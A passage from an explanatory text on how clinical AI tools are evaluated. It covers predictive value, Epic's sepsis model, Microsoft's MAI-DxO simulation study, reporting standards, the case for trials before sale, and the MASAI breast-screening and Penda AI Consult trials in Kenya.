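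Sensitivity is the share of patients with kidney damage whom the program flagged. Specificity is the share of patients without damage whom it left unflagged. A doctor looking at a warning needs a different number, the positive predictive value, which is the share of warnings that turn out to be right. It depends on prevalence, the share of all patients who have the condition:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [(sensitivity × prevalence) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

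The table shows the results of applying a program with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity to 1,000 patients at each of two hospitals. One hospital treats mostly frail patients and the other mostly fit ones.

| | Frail patients | Fit patients |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with kidney damage | 200 (20%) | 20 (2%) |
| Correct warnings | 160 | 16 |
| False warnings | 80 | 98 |
| Positive predictive value | 160 ÷ 240 = 67% | 16 ÷ 114 = 14% |

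The program is equally accurate in both places, but at the second hospital six warnings in seven are false, and doctors there may soon stop reading them. If the developer had tested it on records in which half the patients had kidney damage, 89% of its warnings would have been right. A buyer therefore needs to know how common the condition was among the test patients.

Many programs produce a score, and the hospital chooses the cutoff for a warning. A lower cutoff catches more cases but causes more false alarms. Researchers often summarize performance across all cutoffs with the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the condition scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The AUROC does not reflect how common the condition is, so a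 program with a high value can still give mostly false warnings when the condition is rare.

A treatment recommendation for Mrs. Dunn has no such reference standard, but testers can still measure how well the software does parts of the task, such as the share of contraindicated drugs it marks red. To judge the rest, they need a masked panel like the one in Bangkok or evidence on how patients fare.

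### From old records to live patients

Developers usually hold out some records before training and test the program on them afterwards. A program that has only memorized its training cases will fail this test. But the held-out records come from the same hospital and reflect the same practices. If doctors there order an extra kidney test only when they are already worried, the program may learn to treat the order itself as a danger sign. Because the held-out records contain the same pattern, the program will score well on them too.

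Records from another hospital can expose that shortcut, along with differences in patients, equipment and local treatment. But they are still old records, and may include results that arrived after the doctor had to decide.

Testers need simulated cases to cover rare situations. A few hundred real records might not include one lung cancer patient with severe bleeding, but testers can write 50 such cases in an afternoon. Simulation is good at finding errors like the bevacizumab recommendation, but it misses problems that testers don't think to include.

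In silent running, the software processes current patients' data, but the doctors treating them don't see the output. This reveals when data are missing, for example when a patient's kidney results reach the record an hour after the program has recommended cisplatin. The hospital also learns how many warnings its staff would receive each day. Researchers need to decide beforehand when they would alert the treating doctors, because they may notice that a patient is about to get a dangerous drug. Silent running cannot show how doctors would respond to the advice.

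That takes supervised early use, in which a few trained doctors see the output and someone reviews every case. Such a review could have caught the Jupiter surgeon's misunderstanding of where Watson's advice came from. Early studies are usually too small to rule out uncommon harm. If the true rate of serious harm is 1%, the chance of seeing none in 300 patients is:

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

If an AI system's recommendations cause no harm in 300 cases, the true rate of harm could still be about 1%, or five patients a year at a hospital that treats 500 annually. Statisticians estimate this limit with the rule of three: after *n* cases without harm, the upper limit on the true rate is roughly 3 ÷ *n*. Ruling out a rate of one in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 cases without harm. The calculation assumes that someone would recognize the harm if it occurred.

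Only a randomized trial gives a fair comparison of patients treated with and without the software. Chance decides who gets it, so the groups should be alike in other respects. The Korean liver cancer study was not randomized. Researchers often randomize whole clinics rather than individual patients, because a doctor who learns something from the software would also apply that knowledge to patients in the comparison group.

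A trial of whether AI advice improves survival can require thousands of patients. The Manipal tumor board changed 13.6% of its decisions after seeing Watson's advice. If 70% of patients normally survived two years, and each changed decision raised a patient's chance to 80%, survival across all patients would rise by only 1.4 percentage points. A trial would need about 17,600 patients per group for an 80% chance of detecting that difference. Researchers could instead randomize only the patients on whom the software and the board disagreed, and show the board the advice for half of them. This would take about 290 patients per group if the board always followed the advice it saw, and more if it didn't. The board would still have to see all warnings about contraindications, because hiding them would be unethical.

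Patients, drugs and record systems keep changing after a trial ends. Monitoring after release can reveal a gradual loss of accuracy and harms too rare for any trial to detect. But it usually lacks a comparison group, and staff report only the mistakes they notice.

### Epic's sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, an American supplier of electronic medical records, released a program that scored patients' risk of sepsis every 15 minutes, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. In 2021, University of Michigan researchers published a check of its scores against 38,455 hospital stays. The program's AUROC, which measures how well the scores separated stays with sepsis from those without, was 0.63 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The program raised alerts in 6,971 stays,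 of which 843 (12%) involved sepsis, and it missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases.

Epic had reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 from three sites, according to *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*. Part of the gap came from how sepsis was defined. One of the Michigan researchers said in Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that it defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considered imprecise and of little clinical use.

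The timing of the predictions also mattered, because the program used antibiotic orders as an input and a doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already. A later study by Kamran and colleagues found that accuracy fell when they counted only earlier predictions, according to 2 Minute Medicine's *Artificial intelligence prediction model demonstrates limited potential for early sepsis detection*.

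Poor results also occurred outside Michigan. The meta-analysis pooled data on 922,754 patients and found an AUROC of 0.65. But *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites external results ranging from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83, so a hospital could not have predicted its own result from the pooled figure.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which hospitals tune on data from their own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 patient encounters at four American health systems. Staff received alerts from the new version while the old one ran silently on the same patients. The new version had a higher AUROC at every site, ranging from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84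 for the old one. To compare the sites, the researchers set each cutoff so that the model caught 60% of the sepsis cases in the analysis.

| Health system | Sepsis rate | AUROC, new version | Cutoff (score out of 100) | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
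| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

MetroHealth had the highest AUROC, but a smaller share of its alerts were correct than in Oregon, where sepsis was more than three times as common. A score of 20 would have set off an alert only in Michigan, so a hospital that copied another's cutoff could miss many patients or overwhelm its staff with alerts.

The 60% figure also leaves out some patients. On Epic's advice, the researchers ignored scores from the first hour if no blood count was available and excluded patients who met the criteria for sepsis during that hour. This removed 30% of the sepsis cases at Michigan. If those count as missed, the program caught about 42% of all sepsis cases there.

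The predictive values in the table are calculated for whole hospital encounters, so an alert counts as right if sepsis follows at any time before discharge. But nurses and doctors have to respond to individual alerts. When Wong and colleagues checked whether sepsis followed within four hours of each high score, it did for only 2% to 4% of the scores. They recommended silencing repeat alerts and testing the program locally.

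The comparison may make the new version look somewhat better than it is. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* explains that Epic trained the new version on the Sepsis-3 definition, which Wong and colleagues also used to score it. That definition requires doctors to have ordered cultures and antibiotics. An alert that prompts those orders could help a patient meet the definition, and only the new version was sending alerts. Neither effect is likely to explain the whole improvement. The study measured prediction and did not test whether the alerts saved lives.

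Hospitals had been using the new version for years before this test appeared. In August 2025, 731 hospitals in 95 organizations used it, and more than 100 organizations still used the original.

### What simulation showed about MAI-DxO

Microsoft's MAI-DxO has to gather the facts about a patient as well as interpret them. Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) describes how the system uses a simulated panel of clinicians to choose questions and tests, and revises its assessment as the answers arrive. Microsoft published its main study in *Science* in October 2026.

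*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the research, describes the simulation. It used 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The doctor or AI system started with two or three sentences about the patient and had to request everything else from a "gatekeeper", a language model holding the full case. If the published case did not mention a requested test, the gatekeeper invented a plausible result. Another model graded the final diagnosis, counting it as correct if it would have led to largely the same treatment as the published diagnosis. Physicians reviewed 508 of the gatekeeper's replies and flagged eight as possible problems, but concluded that none gave away the diagnosis.

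In the *Science* study, MAI-DxO was right in 83% of these cases. Physicians scored 36% with textbooks and online references and 22% without them, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%.

These results are strong evidence that the system can choose useful questions, which a test on completed records cannot measure. In one of Nori and colleagues' cases, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitizer. A language model used without the panel followed up possible antibiotic poisoning with a brain scan and reached the wrong diagnosis, at an estimated cost of $3,431. MAI-DxO's questions included one about hand sanitizer. The simulated patient admitted drinking it, which a real patient might not have done, and the system reached the right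 diagnosis for $795.

The system outperformed doctors working alone on simulated cases, and a hospital with specialists should expect a smaller advantage. Access to references alone raised the physicians' score by 14 percentage points. The 21 physicians in the 2025 study were all generalists, who in practice would have referred many of these patients to specialists. The *Science* study did not include specialist teams either.

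None of the patients in the difficult cases was healthy or had a harmless complaint, so Nori and colleagues could not measure false positives. A system that suggests rare diseases too often could do well on such cases but recommend biopsies for healthy people. *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models*, a study of Google's diagnostic system AMIE on cases from the same journal, also cautions that success on these cases does not measure a physician's broader competence. The emergency cases partly address this objection, because they were closer to ordinary practice and the system still led by a wide margin.

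Tests that use real patient records don't rely on invented test results. In April 2026, researchers at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston reported that a reasoning model from OpenAI matched and often outperformed doctors in experiments, some of which used the records of past emergency patients. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026) describes how the team tested the model at three points between arrival and admission. Those patients' care was already over, so the model's answers could not affect it.

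Microsoft plans a prospective study at Beth Israel Deaconess but has given no start date. Patients will interact with MAI-DxO, and researchers will compare its assessments with physicians' independent ones. The study will show how MAI-DxO performs with people who forget, ramble or conceal things, but not whether patients recover better when their doctors use it.

### What researchers should report

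Several groups of researchers and journal editors have written checklists so that readers can judge such studies.

| Standard | Kind of study | Examples of what it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| TRIPOD+AI (2024) | Building or testing a prediction model | Source of the data, definition of the outcome, missing data, performance in different groups of patients |
| DECIDE-AI (2022) | Small-scale early use with live patients | Users' training, how often they followed the advice, errors, changes to the software during the study |
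| SPIRIT-AI (2020) | Plan for a clinical trial | Software version, how staff will enter data, how researchers will analyze errors |
| CONSORT-AI (2020) | Report of a completed trial | The same details as carried out, and how the output affected decisions |
| TRIPOD-LLM (2025) | Language models in health care | Model version and date, prompts, how people judged the answers |
| CHART (2025) | Chatbots that give health advice | Exact questions and dates, who scored the answers and by what rule |

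Some of these items address gaps in the Watson studies. For example, under CONSORT-AI, trial researchers should explain how they obtained the input data and what expertise this required, which Coieraומ raised in his complaint about data entry at Manipal. The version and date matter especially for chatbots, because a company can replace the model behind a product while keeping the name.

A checklist improves how a study is reported but does not change its design. A full description of Manipal's one-sided second review would not make the review any less one-sided, but it would let readers see the problem.

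### Should a trial come before sale?

IBM sold Watson for Oncology without a clinical trial. In September 2017 Scientific American reported that no independent study had examined whether the product worked, and that IBM's studies of its effect on doctors and patients were still unfinished. Pilar Ossorio, the law and bioethics professor, thought companies should have to prove safety and efficacy first. The argument for her position has five premises:

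1. Software that influences treatment can harm patients as well as help them.
2. Tests on records, simulated cases and silent output cannot show whether patients do better when doctors use the software.
3. A prospective trial can show this.
4. A company that has not run the trial before sale will probably not run it afterwards.
5. Patients lose less by waiting for the trial than by receiving care guided by software that may not work.

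Norden rejected the second premise, at least for Watson. "Has there ever been a randomized trial of parachutes for paratroopers?" he asked. He said the value of bringing the best information to medical decisions was intuitively obvious, and that doctors accept many practices without randomized trials.

He was right about medical practice, since many NCCN recommendations are based on lower-level evidence. But parachutes don't need a trial because their benefit is huge and immediate, and the alternative is almost certain death. Watson's patients already had doctors, and any benefit would have been a modest difference in survival, months or years later, among people who varied greatly in health. Effects like that are hard to judge by intuition. The comparison also depends on Watson having supplied the best information, a claim that Norden had disputed in his own slides and that a trial would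 have tested.

The speed of updates is a better objection to the third premise. IBM issued 11 releases in a year, so a two-year trial would have described a product that no longer existed. But some of the findings would still apply to later versions, such as whether doctors read the supporting articles or misunderstand what the color green means. If a product changes so much that no earlier evidence applies, the company can't rely on its old agreement studies either.

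The strongest evidence for the fourth premise is Norden's internal warning that a rigorous study could embarrass IBM. Yoon Sup Choi, a South Korean venture capitalist who wrote a book about AI in health care, reached the same conclusion from outside the company. He told STAT that neither South Korea nor the United States required a trial, and that with hospitals already using Watson, a disappointing result would be "really bad news to the whole IBM". A company needs a good trial result to win customers before it starts selling, but a trial run after that can lose the customers it already has.

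Norden may have had a sensible reason to wait. He had proposed ways to improve the training, and testing a product with known faults can waste money and patients' time. But this would justify postponing the trial only if IBM had stopped selling the product while it fixed the faults, which it did not do.

The fifth premise is the hardest to defend because delay can lead to avoidable deaths. If a program would raise survival by two percentage points among 10,000 patients a year, waiting two years for a trial would result in 400 more deaths. Waiting does the most harm at hospitals without cancer specialists, such as UB Songdo in Mongolia, because they have the most to gain. Uhn Lee of Gil Medical Center thought AI's spread through medicine was inevitable and asked, "why don't we just start early?"

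But selling a program at once would cause the same 400 deaths if it lowered survival by two points, and without a trial nobody knows whether it helps or harms patients. AI will eventually spread through medicine, but that is no reason to trust a particular product. A company can also shorten the delay by installing the software at hospitals in random order and comparing the early hospitals with those still waiting. Few companies could install a product everywhere at once anyway. Researchers using this design would have to separate the software's effect from other improvements in care over the same months.

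The argument therefore supports a trial before general sale for software that recommends treatments, especially where doctors lack the knowledge to check its recommendations. A program that only displays the relevant guideline page can do less harm, so good tests on patient records and with users may be enough.

### When a new version needs new testing

Repeating a full trial for every release would stop useful corrections from reaching patients. A reasonable plan bases the tests for each release on what has changed.

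| Change | Minimum new testing |
|---|---|
| Screen layout or wording | Supervised use by a few doctors, to check that they understand it |
| A new drug or revised guideline | A fixed set of earlier cases, plus new cases about the changed advice |
| A new underlying model | The fixed set, outside records, and silent running beside the old version |
| A new cancer or country | Local records, silent running and supervised use, and a trial if the treatments or users differ greatly |
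| Acting without a doctor's approval | A new randomized trial |

The fixed set matters because an update can raise average accuracy and still make some advice worse. Suppose the old version is right in 440 of 500 test cases and the new one in 450. The new version may have corrected 30 mistakes and introduced 20, and a doctor should look at those 20 before release. A set that included healthy 82-year-olds from other countries could have shown whether the age limit IBM added for Shanghai affected them. Developers also need to add fresh cases and keep some secret, or they may tune the software to the test.

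Hospitals that use a general chatbot may not know when its model changes. They can ask the supplier for notice, or for the right to stay on a tested version until they have checked the next one. Staying on an old version is risky if the update corrects dangerous advice, so hospitals need a faster way to adopt urgent fixes and monitor them closely afterwards.

Better software can also change how carefully doctors check it. Suppose an old version gives bad advice in 10% of cases and doctors catch 80% of the mistakes, so 2% of patients receive uncorrected bad advice. A new version is wrong only 5% of the time, but doctors have come to trust it and catch only half of its mistakes. Now 2.5% of patients receive uncorrected bad advice, although tests of the software alone would show an improvement. A hospital can detect this increase only by testing the doctors and the new version together.

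## What prospective trials of clinical AI have found

In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The Swedish MASAI trial, which included almost 106,000 women who came for routine breast screening, tested whether radiologists working with AI software could do less of this reading without missing more cancers.

### Breast screening in Sweden

Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned each woman to have her mammograms read by two radiologists, as usual, or with AI support. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the main outcome. There were 53,043 women in the AI group and 52,872 in the other, according to the ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*.

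In the AI group, the software scored each mammography examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*. The software also helped the radiologists find suspicious areas, but they made the final decision on every examination.

The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed between a clear screening and the next one, or within two years of a woman's last screening. Most women in the AI group had one fewer reader, so the researchers set out to show only that this rate was no more than 20% higher than in the comparison group.

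The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI (about 82 women) and 1.76 without (about 93), a ratio of 0.88. The 95% confidence interval, the range of true ratios reasonably compatible with the data, ran from 0.65 to 1.18. The trial met its aim because 1.18 is below 1.20. The interval also includes 1, which would mean no difference, so the 12% fall could be due to chance. A trial would need around 590,000 women in each group to have an 80% chance of confirming a fall of that size.

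The detection rates in the table come from *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, and the other figures from Gommers and colleagues.

| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (95% interval) | 80.5% (76.4% to 84.2%) | 73.8% (68.9% to 78.3%) |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

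Screening found about 338 of 420 known cancers with AI and 262 of 355 without. The AI group had about 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers. Two randomly assigned groups of this size should develop about the same number of cancers. Apart from any difference due to chance, the AI group's 65 additional cancers must be tumors that would otherwise have been found at a later screening or never.

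Screening can save a woman's life by finding a tumor before it spreads. It can also lead to unnecessary surgery and drugs by finding a tumor that would never have troubled her, which is known as overdiagnosis. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* argues that finding the extra cancers with AI was beneficial, because most were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. That is plausible, although some tumors are small because they grow slowly. The women's next screenings would provide better evidence, because the AI group should have fewer cancers left to find if AI led to earlier diagnoses.

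The radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%, which implies that about one examination in eight still had two readers. A clinic that already uses one radiologist per mammogram would not save this time. The trial tested version 1.7 of the Transpara software. On past Norwegian mammograms, a newer version gave its top score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1%. For interval cancers, the share stayed at about 45%, so more than half of the women with these cancers would still have had a single reader.

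Swedish cancer charities, regional cancer centers and the government paid for the MASAI trial. It is strong evidence for using this software in this kind of screening program, though the evidence that the software finds more cancers is stronger than the evidence that it reduces interval cancers.

### AI Consult in Nairobi

Penda Health runs low-cost clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who have three years of training and a supervised year, treat most of the patients there and often have no senior colleague to ask. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) studied AI Consult, a language-model tool that checks these officers' work, in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*.

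The tool runs inside the electronic record. When an officer finishes typing in a field such as the diagnosis or the prescription, the software sends the notes so far to OpenAI's GPT-4o, along with instructions based on Kenyan guidelines. A green mark means the model found no concern, and a yellow one offers advice the officer can open or ignore. The officer has to acknowledge a red alert before continuing, but can then change the plan or leave it alone.

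Penda gave the tool to a random half of the officers at 15 clinics in early 2025. The study reports 39,849 visits in total, although its two groups add up to 39,579. A panel of 108 physicians, who did not know which officers had the tool, rated the notes from a sample of 5,666 visits. A score of 1 or 2 out of 5 counted as an error.

| Kind of error | Without AI Consult | With AI Consult | Relative reduction (95% interval) |
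|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 28% | 19% | 32% (22% to 41%) |
| Tests | 35% | 31% | 10% (1% to 19%) |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% (7% to 24%) |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 13% (7% to 18%) |

The error rates in the middle columns follow from two figures that Korom and colleagues report. For treatment, the tool prevented one error in every 13.9 visits, or 7.2 per 100. This was a 12.7% reduction, so the rate without the tool must have been about 57 per 100. Even with the tool, the physicians found a treatment error in about half the visits. Their broad definition of error included unnecessary drugs and missing follow-up instructions.

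Physicians who rated the same visit often disagreed about whether it contained an error, with kappa values of only 0.22 to 0.29. Random disagreement like this is more likely to hide a difference between groups than to create one. The physicians also saw only the notes and not the patients, which is a more serious problem because they could not distinguish an officer who asked about allergies but wrote nothing down from one who never asked. Officers with AI Consult wrote longer notes, with a median of about 600 characters against 490 by the end of the study, partly because the tool flagged gaps. Some of the improvement, especially in history-taking, may therefore reflect better record-keeping. Officers with the tool also prescribed fewer wrong drugs, which better record-keeping does not explain as easily.

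The effect on patients was much less clear. When Penda telephoned eight days later, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% of the others said they were not feeling better. That difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.23), and Penda got answers for fewer than 40% of visits. Whether patients sought care elsewhere was also a poor measure of the quality of their care. Those who had received an inappropriate drug were less likely to do so than those who had not (7.9% against 12.3%), perhaps because they had been given the medicine they wanted.

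Penda's staff filed 12 safety reports during the study, and reviewers found none in which AI Consult's advice had caused harm. One patient died in each group. In the group without the tool, a young adult came in with chest pain and a fast heartbeat. AI Consult was running silently and produced several red alerts about the heart and lungs, but the officer could not see them. The patient who died in the group with the tool was an infant with low oxygen. AI Consult recommended giving oxygen, but red alerts did not yet appear reliably on officers' screens.

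The tool had little measurable effect on diagnosis or treatment in its first month. Penda then appointed colleagues to coach the officers and told each officer how they ranked in resolving red alerts. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert fell to 20% in the AI group, compared with 40% in the other group, where the software ran silently. A typical visit took 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 minutes without it.

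OpenAI paid for the study and took part in the analysis and reporting, and several of the other researchers worked for Penda. Those ties are a reason to repeat the study independently, particularly with a trial that measures patient outcomes, because error ratings are process outcomes, which measure how clinicians gave care.

### The randomized follow-up

The repeat study began on April 22, 2025, four days after the first ended. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomized 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*). The officers again made the final decisions. *Nature Medicine* published the results on June 26, 2026, according to NIHR Birmingham BRC's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026).

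The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with the same symptoms, unplanned emergency care, a missed diagnosis and death. Research assistants telephoned the patients, and Kenyan family physicians judged each possible failure without knowing which group the patient was in.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with AI Consult and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After adjustment for clinic and officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The trial therefore did not show that AI Consult helped patients.

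The raw figures favored the group without AI Consult and the adjusted figures favored the group with it, which is unusual. The groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. Zimmerman supplied 23% of the AI Consult group and 9% of the other, while Pipeline supplied 2% and 13%. If treatment failed more often at the clinics that supplied more of the AI Consult group, the raw comparison made the tool look worse than it was. Still, a result that changes direction with adjustment is weak evidence of a benefit.

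The trial also does not show that the tool is useless. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that it led to five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more. They had planned a trial large enough to detect a halving of failures, from 2% to 1%, which is a large effect to expect when 98% of patients do well anyway. Confirming a fall from 2.0% to 1.5% would take about 16,000 patients in each group, using the trial's allowance for similarity between patients of the same officer.

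Reviewers again preferred the notes written with AI Consult. In a sample of 2,000 visits, the odds of a better rating were 74% higher for the diagnosis and 71% higher for the treatment plan. But some direct measures of care hardly differed:

| Measure | With AI Consult | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with fever who received antibiotics | 76% | 79% |
| Patients with fever whose antibiotic treatment was correct, including those who rightly got none | 42% | 46% |
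| Adults with a new diagnosis of high blood pressure | 4.7% | 5.5% |
| Children under five assessed for malnutrition and diagnosed with it | 38% | 36% |

None of these differences was statistically significant, and the fever and malnutrition groups were small. Even so, the differences make it doubtful that every improvement in the ratings reflected better care.

One significant difference favored the officers without the tool, who identified 54% of the patients they assessed as at risk of diabetes, compared with 50% for officers with it. Agweyu and colleagues suggest that AI Consult had recognized some of these patients as already diabetic. Their published counts give this explanation little support, because the AI group had 32 diabetes diagnoses and the other group had 33. The difference could also be due to chance, since the trial compared many secondary outcomes without correcting for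 their number.

Officers left much of the tool's advice unused. Experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged the advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 92% of them, and to some degree unsafe or inappropriate in 4%. Officers followed it fully in 20% of cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The trial offered no incentives to use the tool, whereas coaching had been central to the first study. The better models OpenAI has released since GPT-4o would probably have made only a limited difference to officers who were already setting aside sound advice.

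Some officers in the comparison group may have used AI Consult during the earlier study. If they remembered what they learned from it, the difference between the groups would shrink. Officers with the tool did seem to learn from it in that study, where the share of their visits that began with a red alert fell from 45% to 35%.

Reviewers attributed none of the trial's 33 hospitalizations and deaths to the tool. By the rule of three, the tool could still cause serious harm in up to about one in 1,600 patients, assuming the reviewers would have recognized such harm. The language model cost four cents per patient, and spending on antibiotics fell by 15 cents. The Gates Foundation paid for the trial. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no part in the design or analysis. Two of the researchers held stock options in Penda.

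Individual patients may benefit even when the average result doesn't show it. Michigan Public (2026) reported that Njeri, a clinical officer at Penda, heard a whoosh in an infant's chest and sent the child to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. She credited AI Consult and said she would have missed the defect "on any other day". She may be right, but nobody can know what she would have done without the tool. A trial that follows patients for only 14 days could also miss much of the benefit, because an undiagnosed heart defect may cause no obvious symptoms for months.

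### Hospital alerts and heart tracings

Older kinds of AI have a longer record in live care. In *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, Taj, Osman and colleagues (2026) looked for studies in which clinicians saw the software's output while they could still act on it. The nine studies they found, six of them randomized, covered 110,452 patients and one group of 50 physicians.

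| What the software did | Setting and design | Patients | Result with AI, compared with usual care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged heart tracings that suggested a weak heart | 45 US primary care sites, randomized | 22,641 | New diagnoses in 2.1%, against 1.6% |
| Warned of sepsis and notified a pharmacist | One US emergency department, randomized | 598 | Antibiotics after 2.3 hours, against 3.0; 24.1 days alive and out of hospital in the first 28, against 22.5 |
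| Warned that a ward patient was deteriorating | 19 US hospitals, introduced in stages, not randomized | 43,949 | Death within 30 days 16% less likely (95% interval 10% to 22%) |

In all three trials, clinicians decided how to act on the output. In the third trial, nurses working remotely reviewed the scores, so ward staff did not have to deal with every alert. Taj and colleagues conclude that how a hospital routes alerts matters about as much as the model's accuracy. The sepsis trial supports this, since a pharmacist who gets a message can prepare the antibiotic at once.

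In the heart-tracing trial, the software led to about five more diagnoses of a weak heart per 1,000 people. This process improvement may or may not help patients. Effective drugs exist for the condition, but the trial measured diagnoses, and a patient benefits only if treatment follows and works.

Four of the nine studies reported fewer deaths, but three of these were not randomized. One compared sepsis patients according to whether a clinician had confirmed the alert. Clinicians probably confirm alerts sooner when they have more time or the case is clearer, so those patients might have done better even without the software. In the only randomized trial with death as its main outcome, the benefit was concentrated among patients the algorithm had rated high-risk. The only language-model trial, with the 50 physicians, found no improvement in diagnostic reasoning.

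### How many trials there are

The number of randomized trials depends on what reviewers count. *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare* (Ceccarelli, Montagnani and colleagues, 2026) included 54 trials of AI in real health care, based on a search up to January 2026. It cites an earlier review with different inclusion rules that had already found 86 by 2023, so 54 is not a complete count.

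Forty of the 54 trials had a positive result, nine found no difference, four were mixed and one favored the comparison group. The 17 trials of software that recognizes patterns in images and signals had consistently good results. Results varied among the 15 trials of software that predicts risks or supports decisions, a group that would include a treatment recommender like Watson for Oncology. The other 22 trials tested conversational programs, many of which coached patients in managing their own illness.

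The 74% success rate probably overstates how well the technology works, because researchers and journals are less likely to publish disappointing results. Ceccarelli and colleagues also considered the trial authors' interpretation when they classified a result as positive. No two trials tested the same system in the same clinical context, so none of the 54 results was directly repeated within the review.

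Many studies have examined language models in medicine, but few are randomized trials that use data from real patients. Chen, Alyakin and colleagues (2026) found 4,609 studies published between January 2022 and September 2025. Of these, 1,048 used data from real patients, and 19 of those were prospective randomized trials. *Reporting Gaps and Challenges in Randomized Trials of Generative AI* counts more randomized trials (73), probably because it also includes trials without patient data.

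Half of those 73 trials had 100 participants or fewer. With 50 people in each group, a trial has an 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 50% to about 76%, but will usually fail to detect a modest one. The 73 trials together enrolled 24,150 people, less than a quarter of the number in MASAI.

Figures on patient outcomes and single-site trials are older and less exact. *The Analytical Framework of Clinical Trials Evaluating Clinical Outcomes* describes Lam and colleagues' review of 39 randomized trials, a third of which measured how patients responded to treatment. The share run at a single site is given as 59% in one sentence and 56% in another, a difference of one trial. *Randomized Controlled Trials Evaluating Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Care* found no cardiovascular AI trial that asked patients to report on their own health.

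Results from single-site trials are especially hard to generalize for decision support, because its effect depends on local staff. If Penda had run its first study only at clinics with enthusiastic coaches, the result would have been weak evidence of the effect at its other clinics.

Marcus reports in *Have LLMs improved patient outcomes?* that Eric Topol, the cardiologist who had criticized Watson's dangerous advice, reviewed the research on language models and found "very little evidence" of better health outcomes. That fits the results of the Penda trial. But most studies have been too small or too short to detect a modest benefit, so the lack of evidence is only a weak reason to think there is no benefit.

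### Why success with images does not carry over to treatment

The best trial results come from what *Augmentation or erosion?* calls perceptual tasks, in which software flags findings in images or during procedures such as colonoscopy. The review treats open-ended reasoning separately because it requires a clinician to turn scattered information into a diagnosis and a plan. Choosing a cancer treatment is open-ended reasoning, and it differs from reading a mammogram in ways that affect both the software and the trial.

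A biopsy or two years of follow-up usually shows whether a woman had cancer at the time of her mammogram, so developers can train mammogram-reading software on confirmed answers and researchers can count its mistakes. A recommendation to give a patient carboplatin has no such reference standard.

The software and the radiologist also work from the same image, which contains most of what they need, whereas a treatment recommender has only the information someone has entered. Mistakes also have different consequences. After a false alarm in breast screening, doctors do more tests before treating the woman, but a patient can receive poorly chosen chemotherapy as soon as her oncologist approves it.

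MASAI's software changed care directly by sending some mammograms to a second radiologist. AI Consult could change care only if a busy clinical officer acted on its advice, and a treatment recommender would similarly depend on an oncologist or a whole tumor board. A trial of such software measures the quality of the advice and the clinicians' response to it together, so either can explain a disappointing result.

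Some treatment decisions resemble mammogram readings in that a test can check them. A laboratory can show within days whether an infection resists the antibiotic that a program recommended, so researchers could test such advice quickly and on a large scale. Most choices between cancer drugs cannot be checked this way.

Taj and colleagues found nine studies, none of which were about cancer treatment. Their review covered general adult medicine, so it cannot rule out a trial in oncology. The closest Watson came to such a trial was the prospective study of 1,000 patients at Manipal, which had no comparison group.

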